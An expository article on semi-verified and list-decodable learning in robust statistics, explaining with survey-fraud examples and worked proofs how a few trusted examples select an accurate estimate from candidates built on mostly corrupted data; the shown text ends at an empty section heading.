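# Semi-verified learning: using a small trusted dataset to learn from mostly corrupted data

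## What problem does a small trusted dataset solve?

Semi-verified learning is a problem in statistics and machine learning theory. Someone has a large dataset in which most examples may be false, and a much smaller dataset of carefully checked examples. The task is to use both datasets to learn about the genuine examples better than either would allow alone.

Online surveys often have this problem. Between March 2022 and April 2023, a team based at Harvard's school of public health recruited parents for a study of the advertising that children see on mobile devices, offering up to $70 for taking part. The screening questionnaire drew 3,561 responses. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (Mozaffarian, Norris and Kenney, 2025) classed 89.2% of them as fraudulent, though the team had no independent way to confirm the classification. The team had more information about the people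 it enrolled, who took an intake call and sent screenshots from the child's device. It discovered the fraud because some of the device data plainly belonged to an adult.

Suppose now that twenty respondents had passed such checks beyond doubt. The other 3,500 or so answers would still include more than 350 honest ones, but the researchers couldn't tell which. They could discard the 3,500 and work with only the twenty. The question in semi-verified learning is whether the twenty can help them recover the information in the other honest answers.

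Survey data can be mostly corrupted in practice. Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026), in *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, reviewed 13 studies of survey fraud and found that between 13% and 97% of responses were fraudulent, with more than half fraudulent in eight of the studies. In an international survey of people with Long COVID, McDuff, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, kept only 17% of 4,663 first-round responses, though some of those discarded were incomplete rather than fraudulent. Fraudulent responses can seriously distort results. In a survey that Willard-Grace and her co-authors ran among caregivers of chronically ill children, 26.9% of the valid records reported a hospital visit in the past year, but including the fraudulent records raised the figure to 42.8%. Filtering may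 not fix this, since most of the standard fraud checks they tested missed more than half of the fraudulent records.

### The setting

The theory describes such cases with a few quantities, written here in the notation of *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017). The large dataset is the *untrusted pool*, with n examples. A share α of the pool, the *honest fraction*, comes from the *target distribution* p\*, which the learner wants to know something about, such as its mean. The remaining (1 − α)n examples can be anything. The learner also has a *trusted set* of k examples that certainly come from p\*. In the Harvard case, n is about 3,500, α is about 0.1, k is the imagined twenty, and p\* describes how people answer the questionnaire when they answer truthfully. The learner does not know which pool examples are honest, but many of the algorithms need a value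 for α, or at least a lower bound on it.

Whether data counts as honest or corrupted depends on the question. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, describe a market-research company that has collected product ratings from many kinds of customers and later wants to know what full-time students like. The dataset does not record who was a student. The company can hire a few students to rate some products and use their ratings as the trusted set. The non-students in the original pool may have answered sincerely, but their ratings count as corrupted for this question because they come from the wrong population.

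A trusted set sometimes arises by accident. Researchers in North Carolina put up flyers in clinics and community locations for a small survey of men who have sex with men, and received 13 responses over six months. Then somebody posted the link on social media. More than 500 responses arrived in one hour, and the total reached 4,709 before the team took the survey offline. Madola, DeWitt and colleagues (2025), in *Attack of the bots*, found the first 13 responses consistent and thoughtful. The later ones were a mixture of bots and some real people that they could not reliably separate, so they judged the data unusable. This looks like a semi-verified problem with k = 13 and an unknown α, but the fit is imperfect. The model requires the honest part of the pool to come from the same distribution as the trusted set, and men who followed a viral link may well differ from men who scanned a code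 in a clinic.

The theory assumes nothing about the false examples. They may come from bots, careless people, or a single opponent who wants to hide p\*. A guarantee has to cover the worst of these cases, so researchers imagine an adversary who writes all (1 − α)n false examples. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in the longer version of *Learning from Untrusted Data*, let the adversary see the honest examples before choosing the false ones. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, also give the adversary unlimited computing power. In the Harvard example, the adversary could read the 350 honest answers and then write more than 3,000 false ones to mislead anyone who analysed the full set.

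This adversary cannot change or remove the honest examples, which remain a fair random sample from p\*. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, also considers adversaries with other powers, and *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) compares them. In the statistician Peter Huber's classical model, the adversary adds false points without having seen the honest ones. In the paper's "strong contamination" model, the adversary inspects a complete honest sample and then replaces some of the points. The power to remove points matters because an adversary could delete parents who gave one particular answer, and the remaining honest parents would no longer represent p\*. Charikar and his co-authors calculate that their error bounds grow by at most a factor of 1/√α against an adversary that can replace points,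 or about 3.2 when α is 0.1.

### Why the pool alone cannot give one answer

Suppose α = 1/2 and each example is a point in the plane. The pool forms two round clouds of the same size and shape, with the right cloud's centre 100 units from the left's. Either cloud could be the honest data, and the other the adversary's shifted copy. The pool has the same statistical properties in both cases, so a method that uses only the pool has no basis for answering differently. If it reports the centre of the left cloud, it is off by 100 units when the right cloud is honest. If it reports the midpoint, it is off by 50 units in both cases. The adversary chooses the distance between the clouds, so it can make the error as large as it likes. More data do not help, because a larger pool would only locate the same two clouds more precisely.

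A smaller honest fraction α allows more clouds. At α = 0.1, the pool can consist of ten well-separated clouds, each holding a tenth of the points, and any of them could be the honest one. Diakonikolas and his co-authors make the general point that a pool mixing 1/α bell-shaped clouds with distant centres has about 1/α valid answers, and no single answer can be close to all of them.

Once honest examples form a majority, a false cloud can no longer match the honest one in size. Charikar and colleagues obtain a single estimate of the mean when α is at least 0.51 and p\* has bounded variance in every direction. Some error remains even then. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an adversary can add noise to two bell-shaped distributions with slightly different means so that both lead to the same pool, and no method can tell which mean is the true one. But when the corrupted share, 1 − α, is small,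 the two means can differ only by an amount roughly proportional to it, whereas an adversary with half the points can move the estimate anywhere.

All this assumes that the learner has only the pool. If the researchers had met one respondent from the left cloud in person, they would know which of the two histories is true.

### Two definitions and their origin

If the pool does not determine a single answer, a learner can return several. In *list-decodable learning*, a method returns a list of m candidate answers, and at least one is guaranteed to be within an error ε of the truth, but the method does not identify which one. This guarantee is useful only if m is limited, because a list of every conceivable answer always contains a good one. Charikar and his co-authors therefore require a list of about 1/α candidates, or at most some fixed power of 1/α. For the two clouds, m = 2 is enough.

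They also give an intuition for why short lists should be possible when most of the data are false. False examples can pull the estimate far only if they look different from the honest ones, and a method can then separate them into their own cluster. Each cluster large enough to be the honest one yields a candidate for the list.

The idea of returning a list came from work on clustering, the task of sorting objects into groups. In *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, first presented in 2008, Balcan, Blum and Vempala imagine documents on tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and artificial intelligence. Documents on the same subject have similarity 1. A tennis document and a soccer document have similarity 1/2, as do documents from the two computing subjects, and every other pair has similarity 0. Suppose the correct clustering has three groups. It could merge either the two sports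 or the two computing subjects, and the similarities don't show which. They borrowed a remedy from coding theory, where a receiver may decode a badly garbled message into a short list of possible originals. Their method likewise returns a short list of clusterings, and a user's choice or further information then determines which one to use.

In the *semi-verified model*, the learner receives n untrusted examples, αn of which come from the target distribution p\*, and k trusted examples, all from p\*. It isn't told which untrusted examples come from p\*, and it has to return one answer. A method for list-decodable learning, which returns a list of candidate answers, can be used in this model by choosing from the list with the trusted examples.

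*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar), describes the scheme without naming it. In the paper, a manager asks a crowd of workers to rate many items. Only a share α of the workers is reliable, and the rest may collude. Reliable workers roughly agree with one another, so they form one large cluster, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items in person and keeps the cluster that agrees best with those ratings. Without the manager's ratings, the task is hopeless for α below 1/2, because dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings exactly but with the items shuffled. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the number of workers. The manager rates last so that the workers cannot adapt their false ratings to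 the check.

Later papers agree on who introduced the semi-verified model but differ slightly on who introduced list-decodable learning. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) credits Balcan and her co-authors, while Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, name both the 2008 and 2017 papers. The definitions have hardly changed. The trusted information can also come from a source other than a ready-made set of examples. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) give the learner limited access to an expert who always labels correctly, while most of the crowd may be adversarial.

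### What the untrusted data are for

Charikar and his co-authors modelled their definition on *semi-supervised learning*, in which a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, such as photographs labelled by whether they show a cat, and must predict labels. Labelling takes human effort, so researchers study whether the unlabelled photographs reduce the number of labels required. Semi-verified learning similarly concerns whether a large untrusted pool reduces the number of trusted examples required. However, an unlabelled photograph lacks only a label, whereas an untrusted survey answer may be complete but false.

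Without any assumption about the untrusted pool, a learner can't count on it to improve on the trusted dataset alone, because the pool might contain no genuine data. Semi-verified learning therefore assumes that a fraction α of the pool is genuine. This makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one, since for some tasks the pool adds nothing even when α is well above zero.

The practical motive is financial, since the same money can often buy either a small dataset that has been checked or a large one that hasn't. The Harvard survey illustrates both options. Online recruitment brought 879 responses in about three months, but only 31 came from eligible parents. Flyers in childcare programmes and other local places, over a longer period, brought fewer responses overall but 147 of the study's 228 eligible ones. In this case the slower method produced more usable answers, so a large, cheap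 pool is not always a bargain. The case for semi-verified learning is strongest where checking each example is expensive and the unchecked data already exist. Meister and Valiant give the example of medical records. A hospital database may cover many people with a certain genetic mutation without recording who has it, and testing a few patients costs far less than testing everyone.

### Measuring distance and error

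The theory often measures how far an estimate is from the truth by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. In the caregivers' survey, 26.9% of valid records and 56.9% of fraudulent records reported a hospital visit. Because the question has only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the difference between these shares, 0.30.

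If a share α of a pool comes from p\* and the rest comes from another distribution, the pool's distance from p\* is 1 − α times the distance between the two distributions. Valid records made up about 47% of the answers to the hospital question, and the two distributions were about 0.30 apart. The pool's distance from p\* was therefore 0.53 × 0.30, or about 0.16, which is the gap between 26.9% and 42.8%. With α = 0.1, the distance can reach 0.9.

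The allowed error is ε. With ε = 0.05, any estimate between 21.9% and 31.9% would count as accurate for the hospital question. The probability of failure is δ, so δ = 0.01 means a method can miss its target in one run out of a hundred. The dimension d is the number of values in each example. The North Carolina questionnaire had 37 items, so d = 37 if each answer becomes one number.

A handful of trusted examples is rarely enough without the pool because the error in their average grows with the number of dimensions, d. If every value varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the average of k trusted examples typically misses the true mean by about √(d/k). With 13 respondents, that is 0.28 for a single question and about 1.7 for all 37, because the small errors in the separate answers add up. It is far easier to use the same 13 respondents to decide which of two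 clouds 100 units apart is the honest one.

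## How do a list of candidates and a few clean examples give one answer?

Choosing between two clouds 100 units apart is easy, but a real pool may yield twenty possible means, some of them close together and none exactly right. In the standard method, the learner builds a list of m candidate means from the pool alone, then compares the candidates in pairs on the trusted examples and keeps one that wins. Charikar and colleagues expected about log m trusted examples to be enough to make the choice, and there is a short proof for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. The same method can choose among distributions or predictors if the pairwise test is changed.

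### Building the list

The pool's variance limits how far the average of the honest examples can be from the average of the whole pool. Suppose the two averages are a distance D apart. Because the honest examples make up a share α of the pool, they add at least αD² to its variance along the line between the averages. If the pool's variance in that direction is V, then D is at most √(V/α), which is about 3.2 when α = 0.1 and V = 1. So the pool's average is a fair estimate in every direction where the pool varies little, and the learner needs alternatives only in the directions where the pool varies a lot.

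This argument locates the average of the honest examples in the pool rather than the mean of p\*. With enough honest examples the two are close, so the difference hardly matters (University of Washington lecture notes, 2025).

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) turns the idea into an algorithm called SIFT. SIFT finds the roughly 1/α directions in which the pool varies most and rescales the data so that no single cluster dominates them. It then lowers the weight of the points that lie farthest out, and repeats. Honest examples lose some weight, but their share of the remaining weight goes up. SIFT stops once the pool has high variance in only about 1/α directions. The weighted average is accurate outside those directions, and a simple clustering step supplies the candidates within them. If p\* has variance at most 1 in every direction and the pool has at least some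 constant multiple of d/α examples, the list has on the order of 1/α candidates and, with high probability, one of them is within a constant multiple of 1/√α of the true mean.

For Gaussian data the best candidate can be closer. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that the smallest error achievable with a list of this length is of order √ln(1/α). Chen and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument, which also shows why the list can be short. A point is plausible if a Gaussian cloud centred there could account for a share α of the pool. Suppose several plausible points all lie at least 10√ln(1/α) apart, and each has a region made up of the locations nearest to it. At least half of each cloud falls in its own region, so each region holds at least α/2 of the pool. The regions don't overlap, so there can be at most 2/α of them, or 20 when α = 0.1. A learner can keep adding plausible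 points at that spacing until no more fit. The true mean is plausible, so it must then lie within that spacing of some point on the list. The argument assumes an unlimited pool and ignores computing time.

### Comparing two candidates

Let a and b be two candidates. The learner draws the line through them and projects each trusted example onto it, which means finding the point on the line closest to that example. It then averages the projections. If the average falls on a's side of the midpoint, a wins, and otherwise b does. In symbols, with x̄ for the average of the trusted examples, the learner computes

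Y = ⟨x̄ − (a + b)/2, (a − b)/‖a − b‖⟩

and declares a the winner if Y is positive. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here measures how far x̄ lies from the midpoint in the direction of a.

The projection reduces an example with a million coordinates to one number. If the data have variance 1 in every direction, the average of k such numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√k, whatever the dimension, because noise in the other directions doesn't affect it.

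More simply, the test picks whichever of a and b is closer to x̄, because a point is closer to a than to b exactly when its projection is. Diakonikolas and his co-authors apply the same fact to single points when they sort a mixture of Gaussian clouds into its parts by assigning each point to the nearest candidate.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the k trusted examples are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. Suppose also that some candidate a lies within r of μ, and that

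k ≥ (2/r²)·ln(m/δ).

The learner outputs any candidate that beats every other candidate at least 4r away from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a candidate exists and every such candidate lies within 5r of μ.

For the proof, suppose a rival b is at distance D ≥ 4r from a, so their midpoint is D/2 from a. The true mean is within r of a, so its projection onto the line through a and b is at most r from a in the direction of b. The projection therefore falls short of the midpoint by at least D/2 − r ≥ r.

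The average of the k projections is Gaussian, with mean equal to the projection of μ and variance 1/k. Candidate a loses to b only if this average deviates from its mean by at least r towards b, which has probability at most e^(−kr²/2). There are at most m − 1 such rivals, so the probability that a loses to any of them is at most m·e^(−kr²/2). The condition on k makes this at most δ.

Suppose a wins all these comparisons. Then a qualifies as an output, so the learner has at least one candidate to choose. Any candidate at distance 4r or more from a has lost to a and doesn't qualify. The learner's choice is therefore less than 4r from a, and so less than 5r from μ. The proof by Chen and colleagues has the same form but gives a looser bound of 8r.

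Candidate a could lose to any of its rivals, and these chances of failure add up to a total risk that grows in proportion to m. Each extra trusted example multiplies that risk by e^(−r²/2), so cancelling the factor of m takes a number of examples proportional to ln m. Only comparisons that involve candidate a matter, so the result doesn't depend on which of two bad candidates beats the other.

In the Gaussian case, the candidate closest to x̄ beats all the others, so the learner can compute the m distances to x̄ and choose the closest candidate instead of running the full set of comparisons.

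The factor of 5 can be reduced by using more trusted examples. If the learner considers only rivals at distance 3r or more, the margin in the proof falls from r to r/2. The final error is then at most 4r, but the learner needs four times as many trusted examples. Lowering the distance threshold further, toward 2r, brings the error close to 3r but requires ever more trusted examples. This proof can't go below 3r, because a rival 2r away may be exactly as close to μ as a is.

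The proof also requires the list to be fixed without knowledge of the trusted examples. Otherwise an adversary could put a cloud of false points exactly at x̄, and the candidate from that cloud would win every comparison. The manager in the crowdsourcing scheme rates last for the same reason.

### Twenty candidates and two trusted examples

When α = 0.1, the 2/α limit gives m = 20. An r of 3 is close to 1/√α, though the theorems don't specify the constant factor, so a real algorithm might do worse. With these values and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (2/9)·ln(2,000), or about 1.7, so two trusted examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 15.

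The nearest rival that matters is 12 units from the good candidate, so the midpoint is 6 units away. The true mean may lie 3 units towards the rival, which leaves a margin of 3 units. The average of two projections has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the rival is chosen only if the average is off by more than 4.2 standard deviations. Even with 19 rivals, the total chance of a mistake is about 1 in 5,000. A list of a million candidates would need only five trusted examples for the same r and δ.

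Without the pool, the natural estimate is x̄ itself. Its typical error is √(d/k), because each of its d coordinates has variance 1/k. An error of 15 then requires k to be about d/225.

| Dimension d | Typical error of two trusted examples alone | Trusted examples needed alone for error 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 4 or 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 707 | about 4,400 |

These figures describe a typical error, whereas the list method's guarantee holds with 99% probability. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) gives a bound for the Gaussian average that allows a fairer comparison. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most √(d/k) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/k). Requiring 99% confidence raises the number of examples needed to 6 when d = 1,000 and about 4,470 when d = 1,000,000, so the contrast remains.

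In a million dimensions, the average of two trusted examples is useless as an estimate because it is typically 707 away from the truth. It can still be used to pick a candidate within 15 of the truth, because almost all of its error lies in directions in which the candidates don't differ.

### When the pool pays

With r = 3, the list method needs two trusted examples in any dimension, while the trusted average needs a number proportional to d. In a thousand dimensions, the pool therefore saves two or three trusted examples, which would rarely justify collecting it. In a million dimensions, it saves more than 4,000. Chen and his co-authors likewise say that choosing from a list is useful when there are far fewer trusted examples than dimensions.

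The saving requires a large pool of untrusted data. The SIFT guarantee needs on the order of d/α examples, which is about ten million for a million dimensions and α = 0.1, before any constant factor. The method therefore suits a learner who already has such a pool or can get one at almost no cost.

With enough trusted examples, the learner no longer needs the pool. The list method can't do better than the best candidate on its list, whereas the error from using the trusted examples alone, √(d/k), keeps falling as k grows. If the learner considers only rivals at distance 4r or more, with the guarantee of 5r, the list method guarantees the smaller error when k is between (2/r²)·ln(m/δ) and d/(25r²). With r = 3 and a million dimensions, that range is from 2 to about 4,400. Considering closer rivals as k grows would raise the upper limit, because the guarantee would move closer to 3r. A longer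 list can contain a closer candidate and so reduce r, but a smaller r also requires more trusted examples.

With the 4r threshold, such a range exists only if d is greater than 50·ln(m/δ), whatever the value of r. For m = 20 and δ = 0.01, d must exceed about 380, but the North Carolina survey has d = 37. Its 13 trusted responses alone give a typical error of about 1.7, while the smallest error this theorem could guarantee from 13 examples and a list of 20 candidates is about 5.4.

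That comparison assumes the worst case, however. If every rival is at least 4r from the good candidate, the good candidate wins and the error is r rather than 5r. With two distant clouds, for example, the winner would be the centre of the honest cloud, which could have an error far below 1.7 if the cloud held many honest answers. The pool can therefore help even in a low dimension if it falls into clearly separate groups.

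The dimension can also be a misleading guide to the error. The survey on heavy-tailed data gives the average's expected squared error in general as the total variance of all coordinates divided by k. That total equals d only when every coordinate has variance 1. If a million coordinates had a total variance of 1,000, four or five trusted examples would again give an error of about 15 without any pool.

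### Data that are not Gaussian

The two-example result depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. If we assume only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of losing to one rival by 1/(kr²). This falls much more slowly than the Gaussian bound, e^(−kr²/2), so the same problem would need 223 trusted examples instead of two.

A majority vote recovers most of the loss. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* describes a tournament that Lugosi and Mendelson devised for estimating a mean without any list. They split the sample into blocks, and one point defeats another if it is closer to the block's average in more than half of the blocks. In the example with twenty candidates, each block can be a single trusted example. By Chebyshev's inequality, one example is closer to the wrong candidate with probability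 at most 1/9. With 26 examples, the good candidate beats every rival at distance 12 or more with probability above 99%. The number of examples needed again grows with the logarithm of m, because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of examples.

### From trusted examples back to a list

The conversion also works in the other direction. Charikar and his co-authors point out that someone who has a semi-verified learner that needs k trusted examples, but has no trusted set, can draw many random groups of k examples from the pool instead. Running the learner on each group as if it were trusted produces a list of answers.

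A group contains only honest examples with probability about α^k, so among (1/α)^k groups, about one should be clean. A clean group is a fair sample from p\* because the adversary can't remove honest examples and, though it may have seen them all, can't know which ones the learner will draw. The semi-verified guarantee therefore applies to that group, and the list contains an accurate answer. The learner can't tell which group is clean, so it has to return the whole list.

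With α = 0.1 and k = 2, this means 100 pairs. The chance that at least one of them is clean is only 63%, and raising it to 99% takes about 460 pairs. In general, (1/α)^k·ln(1/δ) groups are enough to include a clean one with probability 1 − δ.

Engineers have used a similar approach since 1981, when Fischler and Bolles published a way to work out a camera's position from landmarks in a photograph. Their method fits a model to a few randomly chosen points, repeats this many times, and keeps the model that agrees with the most data. This is risky when most of the data are false, because an adversary can make a false model agree with the most data.

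*List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) describes list-decodable and semi-verified learning as reducible to one another, but the two reductions have very different requirements. Choosing one answer from a list of m candidates takes about ln m trusted examples. To produce a list using a semi-verified algorithm that needs k trusted examples, one must run it about (1/α)^k times, or ten trillion times when k = 13 and α = 0.1.

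Converting a semi-verified learner that uses k trusted examples into a list of roughly (1/α)^k answers is inefficient, but it is still useful for proving limits. If every accurate list for some problem must contain at least M answers, then (1/α)^k must be at least roughly M, so any semi-verified learner needs at least about ln M/ln(1/α) trusted examples. For a problem that needs a million answers at α = 0.1, that is about six trusted examples.

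## How is the best of several candidates chosen from few samples?

The test for means checked which of two points was closer to the average of the trusted examples. Many lists contain other kinds of candidate, such as rules that predict one survey answer from the others, or full descriptions of how often every possible response occurs. Prediction rules are easier to choose between than full descriptions.

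### Scoring predictors on the trusted set

Suppose each of m candidates is a rule that uses a caregiver's other answers to predict whether the child went to hospital in the past year. A rule's error rate is the probability that it is wrong about a new honest respondent. The learner applies every rule to the k trusted examples, counts the mistakes and keeps the rule with the fewest. A rule's *held-out error* is the share of mistakes it makes on examples that were not used to build it.

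Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the held-out error can be from the true error rate. If k independent quantities all lie between 0 and 1, their average misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). Counting a mistake as 1 and a correct prediction as 0 makes the inequality apply to each rule. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of the m estimates is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2m·e^(−2kε²). This sum is at most δ when

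k ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, choosing among ten candidates requires 1,521 trusted examples, and choosing among a million requires 3,823, only about 2.5 times as many. Improving accuracy increases the requirement faster, because halving ε quadruples k.

If every estimated error rate is within ε of the true one, the chosen rule's true error rate is at most 2ε above that of the best rule. This is because the chosen rule made no more mistakes on the trusted set than the best rule did, and each of their two estimates can be off by up to ε. In the example, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

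Two trusted examples were enough to choose among twenty means because the other candidates that mattered were at least 12 standard deviations from the good one. Distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 30% one takes far more data. The 13 trusted responses from North Carolina would give estimates of the error rates of twenty rules only to within about 56 percentage points, which is useless for choosing among them.

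Fewer examples are needed if one of the rules is never wrong, because the learner can then discard any rule at its first mistake. A rule with an error rate above ε remains after k examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is less than e^(−kε), so ln(m/δ)/ε examples are enough. For the same ε and δ, this comes to 139 examples for ten rules and 369 for a million.

### Candidates that are whole distributions

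Now let each candidate be a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible response. A learner needs one to answer many different questions about p\*, or to simulate new data. Let r be the total variation distance between p\* and the best candidate. An algorithm that builds its list from a mostly false pool will rarely include p\* itself, so r is usually above zero. The learner wants a distribution q that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

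distance(p\*, q) ≤ C·r + ε.

This task is called *hypothesis selection*, and C is called the *approximation factor*. The formal definition in *Sample-Optimal Locally Private Hypothesis Selection and the Provable Benefits of Interactivity* (Pour, Ashtiani and Asoodeh, 2023) requires the same C to work for every list and every target.

For predictors, C is 1, because the learner can measure how good each candidate is. An error rate is the probability of a single event, that the rule is wrong. Total variation distance is the largest gap over all possible events, and a small sample can't cover them all. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019) point out in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* that estimating this distance directly takes a number of examples that grows with the number of possible outcomes. If the 37 items in the North Carolina survey were all yes-or-no questions, there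 would be about 137 billion possible response patterns.

### Why likelihood can mislead

The learner could instead choose the candidate with the highest *likelihood*, which is the product of the probabilities of the trusted examples under that candidate. This works well if one candidate is exactly right, but it can fail badly if the best one is only nearly right.

Suppose a survey asks how often a child went to hospital last year, and the learner has two candidates, a and b.

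| | Never | Once | More than once | Distance from p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p\* | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Candidate a | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Candidate b | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Suppose that 70 of 100 trusted respondents answer "never", 28 answer "once" and 2 answer "more than once". Candidate a gives "more than once" probability zero, so the product of the probabilities it gives to the 100 answers is zero. Candidate b is therefore chosen, although it is more than twenty times as far from the truth as candidate a.

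Banning zero probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 99% of p\* is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% is at the value 100. Let a be that same Gaussian and b a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Their distances from p\* are 0.01 and about 0.97. The log-likelihood of an ordinary example is on average about 4 higher under a than under b, while that of an example at 100 is about 5,000 higher under b. About one in every hundred draws is at 100, and each of these outweighs about 1,200 ordinary examples, so b again has the higher total.

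With many examples, maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between distributions. Bousquet and colleagues prefer total variation, partly because points to which a candidate gives very low probability can dominate the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A mistake about 1% of the data adds at most 0.01 to the total variation.

### The Scheffé test

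The remedy is to compare two candidates, a and b, on a single event, called their *Scheffé set*. This is the set of outcomes to which a gives more probability than b does. The probabilities that a and b give this set differ by the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference possible on any event.

In the *Scheffé test*, the learner compares the probability each candidate gives to the Scheffé set with the share of trusted examples that fall in it. The candidate whose probability is closer to that share wins. In the hospital example, the set consists of "never" and "once". Candidate a gives it probability 1.00 and candidate b gives it 0.55, while the trusted share is 0.98. The two respondents who ruined a's likelihood now put it off by only 0.02, while b is off by 0.43, so a wins.

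For two spherical Gaussians with the same variance, the Scheffé set is the half of space closer to a's centre, so a wins if more than half of the trusted examples lie there. This is the same majority vote used earlier to guard the choice of a mean against heavy tails, with one example per block.

The test can pick the worse candidate, but only within limits. Suppose a is at distance r from p\*, b beats a, and the trusted share is within η of the set's true probability. Because a's probability for any event is within r of the truth, a misses the trusted share by at most r + η. As the winner, b misses by no more than that. The two probabilities are therefore at most 2(r + η) apart, and that gap is the whole distance between a and b. Going from p\* to a and then to b gives

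distance(p\*, b) ≤ r + 2(r + η) = 3r + 2η.

So a learner using a single test can choose a candidate whose distance from the truth is three times that of the rejected one, plus a sampling error.

### The round-robin tournament

With more than two candidates, the learner can run the test on every pair and output the candidate with the most wins. Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi showed in their 2001 book on density estimation that this *round-robin tournament* has factor 9.

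The factor of 9 comes from a counting argument. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea to find the largest of several numbers with unreliable comparisons. Let a be the best candidate and w the tournament winner. If w beat a, then w is within about 3r of the truth. If a beat w, then w must have beaten some candidate c that a did not beat, since otherwise a would have more wins than w. Because a did not beat c, c is within about 3r of the truth. Because w beat c, w is within about three times that distance, or 9r.

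This can happen even with unlimited trusted data. In *Density estimation in linear time*, Mahalanabis and Štefankovič (2007) construct a list of four candidates: one at distance about 1/9 from the truth, two identical ones at about 1/3, and one at almost 1, which shares almost no outcomes with p\*. The worst candidate wins the tournament with two wins, narrowly beating both of the identical ones. The best candidate beats only the worst and loses narrowly to each of the identical ones. More examples wouldn't help, because the learner in this construction already knows the exact probability of every Scheffé set.

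### The minimum distance estimate

The *minimum distance estimate*, which Yannis Yatracos introduced in 1985 and Devroye and Lugosi developed further, uses the margins that counting wins ignores. The learner forms the Scheffé set of every pair of candidates. A candidate's score is the largest gap, across all these sets, between the probability the candidate assigns to a set and the share of trusted samples in that set. The learner outputs the candidate with the lowest score.

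A list of twenty candidates has 190 pairs, so the learner checks only 190 events, however many outcomes are possible. This is why the number of trusted examples it needs doesn't depend on the dimension.

The proof that this method has factor 3 resembles the argument for a single test. Suppose that, for every Scheffé set, the trusted share is within η of the true probability. Then:

1. The best candidate a is within r of p\* on every event, so its score is at most r + η.
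2. The chosen candidate w has the lowest score, so its score is also at most r + η.
3. On the Scheffé set of a and w, both candidates are within r + η of the trusted share. They are therefore at most 2(r + η) apart on that set, and so in total variation.
4. The distance from p\* to w is at most the distance from p\* to a plus the distance from a to w, which is at most 3r + 2η.

Setting η = ε/2 gives 3r + ε. The score of w includes its direct comparison with a, so w cannot be two steps away from a, as the tournament's winner can.

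It remains to count the examples. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the trusted share for each pair's set. The chance that any share is off by more than ε/2 is less than m²·e^(−kε²/2), so

k ≥ 2·ln(m²/δ)/ε²

is enough. Since ln(m²/δ) is at most twice ln(m/δ), the number of trusted examples is of order log(m/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,843 examples for ten candidates and 6,448 for a million.

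Mahalanabis and Štefankovič reduce the work by scoring each candidate only on the Scheffé sets that involve it. The proof still holds, but only the shares for the m − 1 sets that involve the best candidate must be accurate. This lowers the requirement to 2·ln(2m/δ)/ε², or 1,521 and 3,823 examples for the same two lists. Choosing a predictor within 10 percentage points of the best takes the same numbers of examples, so choosing a distribution needs no more data. The disadvantages are the factor of 3 and that the learner doesn't find out how far the chosen distribution is from the truth, whereas held-out error measures a chosen predictor directly.

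No method can succeed with fewer examples, up to a constant factor. *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) sketches an argument using a row of coins, each slightly biased towards heads or tails, where every example is one toss of a randomly chosen coin. With a number of coins proportional to log m, there are m patterns of biases such that any two differ in at least a quarter of the coins. Identifying the right pattern takes about log m bits of information. If the biases are of size ε, each toss provides only about ε² bits, so the learner needs about (log m)/ε² tosses. Finding the direction of even one coin's bias with failure probability δ takes about log(1/δ)/ε² tosses.

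The factor matters because total variation distance never exceeds 1. A factor-3 guarantee is empty once r reaches 1/3, and the tournament's guarantee is empty once r reaches 1/9. Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025) explain in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* that a larger factor also requires a longer list of candidates. To get within 0.15 of the truth, ignoring ε, a factor-3 method needs a candidate within 0.05, while a factor-9 method needs one within about 0.017. If the list is a grid over ten parameters, making the grid three times finer multiplies its length by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

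### Why 3 is the limit for answers on the list

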